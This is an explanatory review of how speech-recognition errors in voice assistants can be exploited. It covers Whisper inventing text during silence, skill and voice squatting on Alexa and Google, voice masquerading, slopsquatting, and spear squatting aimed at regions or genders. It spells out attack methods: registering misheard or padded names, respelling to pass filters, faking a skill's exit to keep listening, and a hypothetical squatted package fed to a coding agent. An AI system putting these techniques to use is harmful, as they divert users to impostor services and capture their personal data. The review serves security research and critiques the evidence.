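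Context makes errors much rarer. Mansoor and colleagues also used studio recordings of 107 people reading the same passage, and error rates for normal speech were between 0.8% and 2.5%. The passage is famous, so the recognisers may have seen it in training. Error rates were far higher for the very short utterances in Tay and colleagues' tests. The rate for a request like "ask Lyft for a ride" is probably in between.

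These studio recordings would also allow a better test of predictability. Because 107 people said the same words to the same recognisers, researchers could count the most common error for each word and see how many speakers it affected. In their main results, Mansoor and colleagues sort errors by type instead. Repeating the count with commands and application names would be even more useful.

Omissions can also follow a pattern. On whispered messages, Zoom's recogniser left out 28% of the words and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe left out 1%, although the two had almost the same error rate on normal speech in a quiet room. Two AssemblyAI models dropped the last three or more words from 4 of the 16 whispered messages. Someone who knows which recogniser a service uses could therefore predict that it will drop whispered words, but would find it harder to predict which ones.

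### Text invented during silence

In recent tests, recognisers repeat themselves most clearly in the text they produce when nobody is speaking. For *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of noises, silence and other sounds without speech. It produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of the invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" 10.3%, and the ten most frequent outputs accounted for just over half. The researchers attribute this largely to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data.

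Silence can be scored like one of Kumar and colleagues' words, with "thank you" as its most common error. Its scores of 40.3% and 24.8% would put it in the least predictable of the four groups. But multiplying the two scores gives "thank you" for about one clip in ten, which is a high rate for a phrase that isn't in the audio.

It is much harder to predict what text a particular sound will produce. When Barański and colleagues shortened or lengthened 200 clips, between 18% and 31% of the invented transcripts matched the text from the original clip. Only 1,270 of the 41,231 different outputs in the full test appeared more than once.

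Later work suggests that many different sounds trigger these errors in a similar way. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) compared Whisper's internal activity on clips where it invented text with its activity on clips where it correctly wrote nothing. In one layer of large-v3, they removed four directions, or patterns of activity, that distinguished the two. On a separate set of city sounds, the share of clips with invented text fell from 76.1% to 0.9%, but the change also caused some real speech to be rejected. Such a small change would probably not have worked on new recordings if each sound had caused its error differently.

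Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, compiled a list of 40,891 invented phrases in 100 languages. On 4,421 clips without speech, 53.6% of outputs from large-v3 and 72.1% of outputs from turbo, a smaller version, exactly matched a phrase on the list. However, most of the phrases had appeared only once before, so a match does not always mean that a phrase is common. The clips also came from recordings collected because a recogniser had failed on them, so they can't show how often Whisper invents text in ordinary use.

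Newer recognisers may not have the same problem. Mansoor and colleagues tested only ten clips without speech. Whisper-1, an older OpenAI service, wrote text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching," while OpenAI's newer streaming version of Whisper wrote nothing for any of them.

The kind of invented text also depends on how a recogniser works. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) replaced parts of recordings with silence and counted the extra words. Whisper added 51,797, 86% of them in loops of repeated text. Recognisers built around a pretrained language model added about 38 times fewer, although those that compressed the audio heavily could also loop. Even closely related models don't always loop on the same recordings. When Zolkepli ran turbo on clips that had made large-v3 loop, turbo looped on only 17.2% of them.

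Most of these phrases, such as "thanks for watching", would be of little use to an attacker because they are not commands. Short replies could be more dangerous. "Okay" made up 0.94% of the invented transcripts in Barański and colleagues' test, or about one in 260 clips. If a voice agent has just asked whether to send a payment, and the sound of a passing lorry is transcribed as "okay", the agent could take that as permission. An attacker close enough to make a noise could say "okay" instead, so for now this looks more like a safety problem than a security one.

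## Registering the name that the system hears by mistake

In skill squatting, an attacker publishes a skill under the name that a speech recogniser mistakenly outputs when a user asks for a different skill, so the error directs the user to the attacker's skill. The attacker does this without playing a sound to the victim's device or altering the recogniser.

The attacker starts with a list of the recogniser's most common errors. They search the store for a skill whose name contains a word on the list and replace the word with the error, so that "Quick Calm" becomes "Quick Com". They publish their own skill under the new name once it passes the company's review. When a customer asks for Quick Calm and Alexa transcribes it as "quick com", the attacker's skill opens, and Alexa sends it the customer's words as text until the skill closes.

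The same error may be harmless without the attacker's skill. *Dangerous Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2019) studied Alexa and Google Assistant and found that a slightly wrong name still opened the right skill if the two names sounded alike and no other skill had the wrong one. Once somebody registers a skill under the wrong name, that name matches the new skill exactly. A bank could therefore test its skill, find that it opens reliably, and lose customers to the new skill a month later, even though the recogniser hasn't changed.

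Kumar and colleagues found 31 skill names in Amazon's store that contained one of their 24 predictable words. That is a minimum, because they had recordings of only 188 words. Using their list of confused phonemes, they calculated that an attacker could in theory squat on 16,836 of 23,238 names (72.5%). The real share is probably much lower, since the list correctly predicted an error for only 28% of the new words they tried.

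### A test with 27 pairs of names

To test whether predictable errors open the wrong skill, Kumar and colleagues split their 60 speakers at random into two groups of 30. In the first group's recordings, they found 27 words with a frequent, consistent error. For each word, they built two skills, one named after the word and one named after the error. They then requested the correct skill in the voices of the second group, five times per speaker, and counted how often the one named after the error opened instead.

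| Requests captured | Name requested / name that captured it |
|---|---|
| 100% | Coal/Call, Lung/Lang, Sell/Cell |
| 80–97% | Heal/He'll, Sail/Sale, Accelerate/Xcelerate, Rip/Rap, Mill/No, Con/Khan, Luck/Lock, Lull/Lol, Dull/Doll |
| 53–71% | Outdoors/Out Doors, Calm/Com, Dime/Time, Wet/What, Sweeten/Sweden, Earthy/Fi |
| 16–27% | Full/Four, Outshine/Outshyne, Superhighway/Super Highway, Meal/Meow, Bean/Been, Tube/Two |
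| 3.1% | Main/Maine |
| 0% | Boil/Boyle, Loud/Louder |

The attack worked at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs, or 92.6% (the paper's introduction gives 91.7%). This is a generous standard, because it counts Main/Maine, which captured about five requests in 150. Eighteen of the 27 pairs captured more than half the requests. That is still a high rate for an attack that requires only a name and was tested on speakers whose voices weren't used to choose the words.

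"Loud" failed for a simple reason. "Louder" is a built-in Alexa command, so the device turned up the volume instead of opening a skill.

For the pair Boil/Boyle, Alexa's transcripts of the single word suggest that the Boyle skill should have captured about 94% of requests. It captured none, and Kumar and colleagues found no clear explanation.

Alexa may choose words differently when it is looking for a skill. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it then has fewer options than in free transcription, and they use this to explain the pairs that worked every time. The same mechanism could protect a skill, because Alexa becomes more likely to choose "Boil" once that is the name of a skill the user can open. The pairs that sound identical fit this idea fairly well. Sell/Cell captured every request, Main/Maine almost none and Boil/Boyle none, so something other than sound must explain the difference.

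Whatever the cause, an attacker has to test the complete request rather than rely on a list of transcription errors. Any developer with an Amazon account could run that test.

The experiment's main weakness is that Kumar and colleagues had to assume the public store works like the developer environment they used, because they did not publish the skills for fear of catching real customers. In early tests, they also used skill squatting to build a phishing attack against the American Express skill, but they did not measure how many people it would fool.

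### When "please" opens a different skill

Zhang and colleagues independently discovered skill squatting, which they called voice squatting, and found a version that needs no recognition error. Alexa and Google Assistant chose the longest skill name that matched the user's words, so "Tell me funny cat facts" opened Funny Cat Facts instead of Cat Facts. By the same rule, an attacker could publish a skill called Capital One Please, and it would open instead of the bank's skill when a user said "open Capital One please."

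Zhang and colleagues surveyed 105 Amazon Echo users and 51 Google Home users to learn how people phrase their requests. When shown a list of phrases, 64% of the Echo users and 55% of the Google users said they had used "open Sleep Sounds please". A list can prompt people to tick phrases they rarely say, so the researchers also asked for examples in the users' own words. Half of the Echo users who answered, and 41% of the Google users, included "please" at least once. In the survey, 28% of users reported opening a skill they did not want.

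The researchers then took ten skills from each store and built rivals with an extra word in the name. On Alexa, the rivals with "please", "the" or "app" opened for all ten targets, and those with "my" for seven. On Google Assistant, "app" was the only extra word that worked, apparently because Google filtered out suspicious terms. The filter checked spelling, so when the researchers respelt "my" as "mai" and "please" as "plese", which sound the same aloud, all ten rivals opened on Google too.

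Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary mishearing with real skill names, which are longer than Kumar and colleagues' single words. Twenty people, 19 of them native English speakers, read the names of 100 skills from each store twice, always after the word "open". For an average speaker, Alexa got 45 names wrong both times and Google Assistant got 6 wrong. The Alexa figure depends heavily on the speakers. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018), used only five speakers and reported a figure of 31.

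The researchers chose five misheard names from each person and used the companies' test modes to build a skill with each wrong name. More than half of these skills opened every time. Tests with synthetic voices gave similar results. Alexa misheard 17 names every time Amazon's synthetic voice spoke them, and skills with the wrong names captured requests for 10 of them. For example, "Florida State Quiz" opened when the request was for "Florida Snake Quiz". As with Boil/Boyle, Alexa misheard the other seven names every time but still did not open the attacker's skill.

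### A trial in Amazon's public store

The strongest evidence that squatting works outside a laboratory comes from four Alexa skills that Zhang and colleagues published. The target was Sleep and Relaxation Sounds, the most reviewed skill in the store, which users opened by saying "sleep sounds". The four skills also played sleep sounds, but their welcome messages differed from the target's so that users could notice the mistake. A fifth skill, opened with "incredible fast sleep", served as a control because users were unlikely to reach it by accident. The table gives three weeks of results.

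| Spoken name | Users | Requests the skill could not handle, per user | Sessions ended immediately, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleep sounds please | 325 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| soothing sleep sounds | 294 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
| the sleep sounds | 144 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| sleep sounds | 109 | 1.59 | 0.51 |
| incredible fast sleep (control) | 200 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

People closed Sleep Sounds Please immediately about ten times as often as they did the control. More than a fifth of the requests that the rivals couldn't handle were for sounds that only the target offered. Both results are hard to explain unless some users had reached the wrong skill. But we can't tell from them how many users were misdirected, since some people may have chosen the rivals on purpose. The results also concern extra words and duplicate names, so they are weaker evidence about misrecognition.

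All of these skills passed Amazon's review, as did "smart gap", an imitation of "smart cap". Google approved "walk log", an imitation of "work log". So an outsider could register a confusable name with either company at the time.

Zhang and colleagues also worked out what an attacker could gain from a captured request. Some real skills ask for a phone number, a home address or an email address, and an impostor could ask for the same details. It could also send a false customer service number to the user's phone as a card in the Alexa app.

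A malicious skill could pretend to close. In the survey, 91% of Alexa users said "stop" to end a skill, but Alexa passed that command to the skill and relied on it to shut itself down. A skill could answer "Goodbye", play a silent recording and keep receiving what people said for at least 102 seconds, or longer if someone in the room kept talking. Zhang and colleagues call this voice masquerading. Their skills received 485 requests to stop and 52 attempts to open another skill, and a dishonest developer could have exploited any of them.

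### Slips of the tongue

Sometimes the speaker says the wrong name and the recogniser transcribes it correctly. Hooda and colleagues give the example of a user who wants "the true bank skill" but asks for "the truth bank skill". An attacker can collect common slips like this and register the mistaken names. A perfect recogniser would make this attack more reliable, because it would always transcribe the wrong name as spoken.

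A different team, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), looked for slips of the tongue that cause problems after transcription in *Life after Speech Recognition*. Their tool, LipFuzzer, is a fuzzer, a program that tests software by giving it many slightly faulty inputs. It starts from the commands a voice application expects and uses a model of how people misspeak to generate likely variations. The aim is to find variations that are misinterpreted by the intent classifier, the software that matches a sentence to an action.

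A recognition error can do damage even inside the right application. *Sok* (2024), a survey of attacks on voice-controlled systems, calls this a misunderstanding attack and distinguishes it from squatting that opens a malicious service. The intent classifier accepts approximate matches so that users don't need to memorise exact phrases. This helps when a user stumbles over a word, but it also lets a small error select a different action.

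This argument's first premise does not cover slips of the tongue, because the recogniser has made no error. But slips lead to the same registered names, and victims cannot tell whether they misspoke or the recogniser failed.

### Squatting on the web and in software

People were already registering names that others reach by mistake on many other systems before voice assistants. Suppose a shop called Sail World has a website, a voice skill and a software package.

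| Practice | What goes wrong | Name the attacker registers |
|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | A customer mistypes the web address | saliworld |
| Homophone domains | A customer hears the address and spells it differently | saleworld |
| Combosquatting | A customer trusts an address with a plausible extra word | sailworld-login |
| Bitsquatting | A memory error changes one letter of the stored address | railworld |
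| Slopsquatting | A language model recommends a package that does not exist | sailworld-client |
| Skill squatting | A recogniser writes the wrong word | Sale World |

All six practices depend on a registry where a stranger can claim a name, and on software that assumes the name it receives is the one the user intended. They differ in who or what makes the mistake and how easily an attacker can predict it.

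Registering homophone domains is the closest equivalent on the web. Kumar and colleagues cite 2014 work by Nikiforakis and others, who used words with the same pronunciation to find vulnerable web addresses. A person who hears "sail world" on the radio has to guess the spelling, as a recogniser does, but can check the address on a screen before pressing Enter. Combosquatting resembles Capital One Please, because the attacker keeps the whole genuine name and adds to it.

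Bitsquatting shows that an attacker can profit from random errors. A computer stores each letter as a row of ones and zeros, and heat or a faulty chip can occasionally flip one. The letter "s" is 01110011 and "r" is 01110010, so a single flip turns "sail" into "rail". The attacker can't predict when or on whose computer this will happen, but can list every possible wrong address in advance, because each letter has only a few neighbours that differ by one flip and are allowed in a web address. A popular site has so many visitors that even a very rare error may send some of them to the attacker's address. Speech recognition errors can be much more frequent, but some words, like "unadvised", are misrecognized in too many different ways for anyone to register every result.

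Slopsquatting resembles misrecognition more closely than typosquatting does. Programmers often ask a language model for code, and the code may call for a package, a bundle of ready-made software from a public registry. Sometimes the model makes up the package's name. An attacker can ask the same model many programming questions, note which invented names recur, and publish malicious packages under them. Kumar and colleagues used essentially the same method with Alexa. In both cases the user has made no mistake, the attacker needs only ordinary access to the model, and the error is useful to the attacker only if it recurs.

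A package can do more damage than an Alexa skill because it runs on the programmer's own computer. But a careful programmer can look up a package before installing it, while someone talking to a smart speaker has less opportunity to check a skill.

### The missing criminals

The main objection to treating skill squatting as a serious danger is that if it were so easy, somebody would probably have done it. The evidence for this objection is fairly good.

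Kumar and colleagues searched 23,368 different skill names from December 2017 and found 381 pairs that Alexa might confuse. The list contains about 273 million possible pairs, so a few hundred pairs of similar names could easily arise by chance. Many of the 381 arose because fact skills were popular and Alexa often transcribed "fact" as "facts" or "fax". The researchers examined the pairs by hand and picked out eight that looked odd, including Cat Facts and Cat Fax, but found no clear evidence that anyone had chosen a name to deceive.

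One of the eight confused a real customer. Phish Geek offered facts about the rock band Phish, and Fish Geek offered facts about fish. A reviewer of Phish Geek complained of hearing things like "Some fish have fangs!" The misdirection was harmless, but it happened in the public store without any attacker.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar search of 19,670 Alexa skills from November 2017. Their program turned each name into phonemes and calculated the cheapest way to change one name into another. Swapping phoneme α for phoneme β costs

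WC(α, β) = 1 − [SF(α, β) + SF(β, α)] / [F(α) + F(β)]

Here F is how often a phoneme occurs, and SF is how often one phoneme replaces the other between two accepted pronunciations of the same English word. For example, if two vowels each occur 1,000 times and replace each other 200 times in total, swapping them has a weight of 1 − 200/2,000 = 0.9. Swapping phonemes that never replace each other has the full weight of 1.

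531 skills had a competitor at a distance of zero, meaning its name was written differently but sounded the same or only added a common extra such as "please". 2,630 had a competitor at a distance of up to 1. Google's store had only 1,001 skills and did not allow duplicate names, and the program found four there with a competitor at a distance of up to 1.

The best example of apparently intentional squatting in either search was an Alexa skill with the spoken name "me a dog fact". The name makes no sense by itself, but Alexa would open the skill for anyone who said "tell me a dog fact" to reach the popular skill Dog Fact. It exploited the extra words people say with a skill's name rather than misrecognition. The developer may have wanted more users for a harmless skill.

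Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021) reported the most thorough search in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, collecting 90,194 different skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries in January 2020. For the US store, they compared names by spelling and by three phonetic codes, and found 338 very similar pairs. After removing pairs that sound different, they had 85 possible cases of squatting, of which 32 involved homophones, 29 different spellings, 18 punctuation and 6 spacing.

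They found no systematic malicious abuse. A few pairs came from different developers and did the same job, such as "i. p. lookup" and "eye pee lookup". In several others, the same developer had registered both names. The developer of "Sat Sri Akaal" and "Sat Shri Akaal" probably wanted to reach users whichever way Alexa spelt the greeting. Registering the likely mishearings of your own skill's name is a sensible defence, so a count of confusable names will include some that developers registered to protect themselves.

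Lentzsch and colleagues also played requests for 36 of the pairs through a synthetic voice. For 28 pairs, the same skill opened on both of their test accounts. Alexa usually opened the skill with the standard spelling, such as "snake facts" rather than "snek facts" and "flick finder" rather than "flic finder". A squatter who has to use a misspelling would therefore often fail to get their skill opened. Squatting with a real word, as Call does with Coal, avoids this problem.

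### How much the silence proves

All three searches looked for similar names, so they could not identify a thief from what a skill did with people's answers. The search by Lentzsch and colleagues would probably also have missed errors between words that don't obviously sound alike, such as "Fi" for "earthy". Lentzsch and colleagues note that Amazon may have introduced countermeasures after the earlier research, which would explain why they found so little.

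An attacker could also add malicious behavior after a skill passed Amazon's review. A skill's code runs on its developer's server, and Amazon did not check it again when it changed. Lentzsch and colleagues got a trip planner approved and then changed it to ask users for their phone numbers. A researcher who examined the skill before the change would have found nothing wrong.

These are good reasons not to treat the lack of evidence as proof that nobody tried, but they don't show that anybody did. Squatting on web addresses suggests that widespread abuse would have left more traces. Lentzsch and colleagues cite early research on typosquatting that found thousands of web addresses with small variations on well-known names. The same kind of search in Amazon's store found 85 doubtful pairs, mostly involving spelling variants, trivia and the like.

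The likely profits were also small. Sleep Sounds Please imitated the skill with the most reviews in the store and attracted about 15 users a day, some of whom may have wanted it. Most skills had far fewer users to divert, and an attacker would still have to persuade each one to say something valuable aloud. But publishing a skill took little effort, and a single bank password could make it worthwhile.

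A dishonest developer did not need recognition errors to divert users from another skill, because Amazon allowed different skills to share the same spoken name. In its US store, 9,948 skills did so, including 81 called "space facts". When Lentzsch and colleagues published two skills with the same name about ten days apart, Alexa opened the newer one on all three new accounts they tried, even though that skill asked users where they lived. They also published skills under the developer names Microsoft, Samsung and Ring, but Amazon caught an attempt to use Philips.

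This evidence suggests that skill squatting is a real vulnerability, but criminals seem to have used it little or not at all up to January 2020. The trial with sleep sounds is hard to dismiss. But misrecognition was only one of several ways to send an Alexa user to the wrong skill, and copying a name exactly was easier.

### What is left of this attack in 2026

Google closed its platform for third-party voice applications in June 2023. Since then, an attacker has been unable to publish an application called "walk log" there and wait for people who want "work log". This did not require Google Assistant's recogniser to improve, because removing the registry ended attackers' control over where a recognition error led.

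Amazon instead introduced Alexa+, a version of its assistant built on large language models, in 2025. None of the experiments above used it, so we can't infer from their capture rates how often a misheard name opens the wrong skill today. A language model could make squatting harder by using the rest of the conversation to work out that someone who has been discussing a bank payment wants Capital One, even if the transcript has the name wrong. It could also do so by favouring services the customer has used before.

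The risk would remain wherever the assistant still opens a third-party skill based on a spoken name. It could also change form. If a language model chooses a service from its description, an attacker might write a description that matches many requests, and a misheard word would matter less than how the model interprets the whole sentence. An easy first test would be to repeat Kumar and colleagues' 27 pairs on Alexa+, within complete requests.

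Voice agents that look up names elsewhere may now be a more important target than skill stores. If a programmer dictates "install Claude Code" to a coding agent and the recogniser writes "Cloud Code", the agent could look up the wrong name in a public software registry, where a stranger may have published a package called "cloud-code". This example is hypothetical, and an agent that knows the product may well correct the name. But it meets the conditions for squatting better than most Alexa skills did, because anyone can publish to the registry and the package would run with the programmer's permissions.

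## Errors peculiar to one group of speakers

An attacker who registers "Cloud Code" receives requests from anyone the recogniser mishears. Kumar and colleagues also asked whether an attacker could target speakers from one region or of one gender by registering a name that mainly captures their requests. They called this spear skill squatting, after spear phishing, in which a criminal tailors fraudulent emails to particular people.

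Spear squatting depends on recognition errors that recur among one group of speakers and are rare for everyone else. The usual comparisons between groups don't measure this, because they count how often a recogniser mishears each group and ignore which wrong words it produces. A group may have distinctive errors, a higher error rate, or both.

Suppose, with invented figures, that northerners and southerners each make 1,000 requests for a bank's application. The assistant mishears 400 of the northern requests, but no single wrong name accounts for more than 2% of these errors, so a thief who registers the most common one gets at most 8 requests. It mishears only 100 of the southern requests, but 90 of them produce the same wrong name, and a thief who registers that name gets all 90. The southerners are therefore more exposed to the thief, even though the northerners get far worse service.

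### Who is misheard more often

The best-known evidence of unequal error rates comes from a 2020 study in which Allison Koenecke and her colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the recognisers got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the Black speakers' samples and in fewer than 2% of the white speakers'. The gap was just as large for identical phrases, so it came from how people sounded rather than which words they chose.

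Newer recognisers make far fewer errors, but large gaps remain. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine open models on two collections of recordings. The table shows word error rates for four of the newer ones. The accent figures come from Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud, and the others from Fair-Speech, which contains voice commands recorded in the United States.

| Recogniser | White / Black speakers | Canadian / Indian accent | Women / men |
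|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% / 10.2% | 3.6% / 19.0% | 6.8% / 9.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% / 8.5% | 4.6% / 7.8% | 3.1% / 6.8% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.9% / 11.7% | 4.8% / 7.2% | 4.6% / 9.1% |
| Granite Speech 8B | 7.6% / 12.1% | 4.3% / 12.9% | 6.4% / 10.1% |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of seven ethnic groups on all nine models. The relative gap between groups can shrink when a recogniser gets worse overall. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, but it was three times the model's rate for white speakers. Wav2Vec2, the oldest model, had the smallest relative gap because it did badly for everyone, with an error rate of 41.6% for Black speakers and 26.3% for white speakers.

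Some of the gap in the Fair-Speech figures may reflect differences in what people said. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), who created the collection at Meta, say in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* that they gave 593 people broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, and let them make up their own commands. Ginjala and colleagues write instead that every speaker read the same sentences, which would rule out differences in word choice. The Black speakers' recordings also include many more from men than from women, and men had higher error rates, so the ethnic and gender gaps are partly confounded.

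The two teams also got different results for Whisper small, which they both tested. Its error rate for white speakers was 4.5% in Veliche and colleagues' test and 10.5% in Ginjala and colleagues', although their figures for Black speakers were much closer (17.0% and 18.6%). The teams may have cleaned or scored the transcripts differently. Whatever the reason, the small gap between Black and white speakers for Whisper large-v3 may not be reliable. For the other eight models, the gap was statistically significant.

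Gender gaps are less consistent. Men had clearly higher error rates than women on Fair-Speech, but the rates were nearly equal on Common Voice. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) cites a test of four American dialects in which recognisers did worst for women who spoke minority dialects. Age effects can reverse between recognisers, so a claim that a group is hard to recognise should name the recogniser. On Fair-Speech, people aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper medium (11.8%) and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (2.8%).

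The largest differences are among people with speech disabilities. Dysarthria is a condition in which damage to the nervous system impairs control of the muscles used for speech, often because of cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services in September 2025:

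| Severity | Speakers | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

Eight speakers are too few for precise estimates. Among the four with severe dysarthria, each speaker's average across services ranged from 49.3% to 77.5%. Several of the services now have successors that may do better. Alsayegh and Masood left out recordings of fewer than three words, so they did not measure commands such as "stop" or "yes". Those short commands may matter most to people with motor impairments, some of whom can practically control a device only by voice.

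For people who stutter, the correct transcript can depend on its use. If someone says "call, call J-Joan", a speech therapist may want every repetition, while a phone needs only "call Joan". The word error rate depends on which version counts as correct. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) reviewed recent conference papers and found only one that distinguished the two versions and evaluated both. For a voice agent, the intended words are the better standard, since leaving out a repeated word could otherwise count as an error even when the agent calls the right person.

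### A group's own kind of error

Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.6 extra words for every 100 spoken by people with Indian accents. Its rate was below 1% for American and Canadian accents. The five newest models had rates no higher than 3.1% on the same Indian-accented recordings. Insertions made up half of Whisper large-v3's errors with Indian accents, but only 12% of those made by Whisper medium, an older and smaller version.

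Whisper large-v3 added a total of 495 words to 511 recordings. About 43% of these words were in repeated phrases, such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of", and about 9% changed the meaning. One speaker's advice to "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". Repeated phrases add many words at once, so a few recordings may account for much of the total.

Alsayegh and Masood found that OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes transcribed severely dysarthric English as text in another language. When they told it to transcribe the speech verbatim in English, its error rate fell from 60.1% to 52.9%. Google's Gemini models had less of this problem, and similar instructions did not consistently help them.

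Both findings show that a kind of error can be concentrated in one group of speakers, but neither is enough for an attacker to choose a name to register. For example, knowing that Whisper adds words when transcribing Indian-accented speech doesn't tell an attacker which words it will add.

Research on dialect is closer to what an attacker needs, because it connects errors to particular features of speech. Liang and Wassink cite work showing that recognisers often mistranscribe the habitual "be" in African American English, as in "she be working", which means that she regularly works. They also cite research that uses the sounds of a person's first language to predict the kinds of error a recogniser will make with their English. These predictions, combined with a list of confused phonemes like the one Kumar and colleagues compiled for Alexa, could suggest wrong names worth testing on one group.

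Noise and pauses can change which group's speech a recogniser gets wrong. Background noise raised Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's error rate for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate for Canadian accents fell slightly. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted long silences into the recordings, Whisper large-v3's error rate for Indian accents fell from 19.2% to 14.5%, but its rate for English accents rose from 7.7% to 30.4%. An attacker who lists one group's errors in a quiet room might therefore find the list of little use in a noisy kitchen.

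### Spear squatting on Alexa

To find targeted errors, Kumar and colleagues went back to Alexa's transcripts of the 188 words and applied their two 50% cut-offs to each region's ten speakers separately.

The researchers found 46 words that met this standard in at least one region. Of these, 24 met it in every region, so an attacker could not use them to target particular regions. The other 22 met it in only some regions, including 11 that met it in just one. For example, "pal" systematically became "pow" only for speakers from the Midland, a region in the middle of the country. When the researchers divided the speakers by gender instead, they found 12 words that met the standard for only men or only women.

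They then built skills under the correct and mistaken names, as in their ordinary test, and compared how many requests from the target group and from other speakers went to the skill with the mistaken name. The last column shows whether the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Target group | Name requested / name that captured it | Target group's requests captured | Other speakers' requests captured | Significant? |
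|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | Tool/Two | 34.0% | 14.1% | Yes |
| West | Dock/Doc | 97.4% | 81.6% | No |
| West | Mighty/My T. | 20.0% | 4.1% | Yes |
| New England | Exterior/Xterior | 42.9% | 22.5% | Yes |
| New England | Meal/Meow | 55.6% | 34.3% | Yes |
| Midland | Wool/Well | 50.0% | 32.4% | No |
| Midland | Pal/Pow | 65.9% | 37.7% | Yes |
| Midland | Accuser/Who's There | 26.0% | 4.9% | Yes |
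| Midland | Pin/Pen | 26.3% | 10.0% | Yes |
| Mid-Atlantic | Malfunction/No Function | 36.0% | 27.5% | No |
| Mid-Atlantic | Fade/Feed | 59.0% | 14.7% | Yes |
| Men | Full/Four | 51.1% | 11.8% | Yes |
| Men | Towel/Tell | 83.8% | 46.6% | Yes |
| Men | Heal/He'll | 44.4% | 34.9% | No |
| Men | Lull/Lol | 67.6% | 72.4% | No |
| Men | Exterior/Xterior | 50.0% | 30.3% | Yes |
| Men | Tube/Two | 34.7% | 16.8% | Yes |
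| Women | Preferably/Preferrably | 67.6% | 36.3% | Yes |
| Women | Pull/Paul | 75.7% | 59.4% | Yes |
| Women | Outdoors/Out Doors | 69.5% | 41.5% | Yes |
| Women | Rip/Rap | 97.9% | 66.7% | Yes |
| Women | Hill/Hello | 66.0% | 28.1% | Yes |
| Women | Bull/Ball | 39.3% | 19.5% | Yes |

By this standard, the attack was selective in 8 of the 11 regional tests and 10 of the 12 gender tests.

The table's caption and the text describe the fourth column differently. The caption compares the target group with "the overall population", but the text compares it with everyone else. The text seems to be right, at least for gender. Men were half the speakers, so if Full/Four captured 51.1% of their requests, it must have captured at least a quarter of all requests. The table's 11.8% therefore can't be an average that includes men.

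Attacks aimed at women worked better than those aimed at men, even though Alexa transcribed 71.9% of women's words correctly and 66.6% of men's. A fairness test based on overall accuracy would have identified men as the disadvantaged group. Six of the twelve gender-specific words targeted women, and all six of those attacks were selective, compared with four of the six aimed at men. The attacks on women also captured more of their targets' requests, an average of 69% against 55%. The balance might change with a longer list than 188 words, but a recogniser can still make errors that an attacker could use against a group whose speech it transcribes relatively well.

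Averages can also hide an attack on a small group. Requests for "Accuser" opened the skill Who's There 26.0% of the time in Midland voices and 4.9% of the time in other voices. If a company tested the name on all 60 speakers and averaged the results, it would see a capture rate of about 8%. For a company whose customers live in the Midland, that average would make a serious fault look minor.

However, these attacks were not very precise. Suppose each of the six regions sends 100 requests to the target skill. Who's There would capture about 26 requests from the Midland and about 25 from the other five regions combined. Feed would capture 59 from the Mid-Atlantic and about 74 from the other five. The gender attacks were more precise. If men and women sent equal numbers of requests, about four in five of the requests Four captured would come from men.

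How precisely an attacker needs to target one group of speakers depends on the aim. A thief who imitates a regional bank doesn't need precision, because nearly all the bank's customers are in the region. The thief's success depends more on how often the error affects those customers. Precision is more useful for avoiding discovery. If the wrong skill almost never opens for the people who investigate complaints, they may conclude that the customer misspoke.

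### Weaknesses in the evidence

Each region had only ten speakers, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the size of their data limits their results. The figure for "accuser" fits 13 captures in 50 requests, with each of the ten speakers making five requests. Just three people could account for all 13 captures, so the result may reflect a few unusual voices rather than a Midland way of speaking.

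The researchers also seem not to have set aside separate speakers for these tests, though they did for ordinary squatting. If all ten Midland speakers took part, the tests included the people whose errors had suggested the word. The tests would still show that errors in transcribing single words can open the wrong skill, but they would be weaker evidence that the attack works on other people from the same region.

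The researchers' method of choosing words could also exaggerate regional differences. If Alexa got a word wrong 51% of the time in one region and 49% of the time in the others, the error could count as systematic in that region alone. This may explain why Dock/Doc, which Kumar and colleagues chose to target speakers from the West, also captured over 80% of requests from other speakers. Lull/Lol, chosen to target men, captured slightly fewer requests from men than from women.

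The paper describes no correction for running many tests. With 23 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would look significant by chance even if the groups didn't differ. The simplest correction, dividing 5% by 23, would require a p-value below about 0.002. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if chance alone were at work.) Exterior/Xterior in New England, with a p-value of 0.028, would fail. The table lists the other 17 significant results only as "< 0.01", so we can't tell how many would pass.

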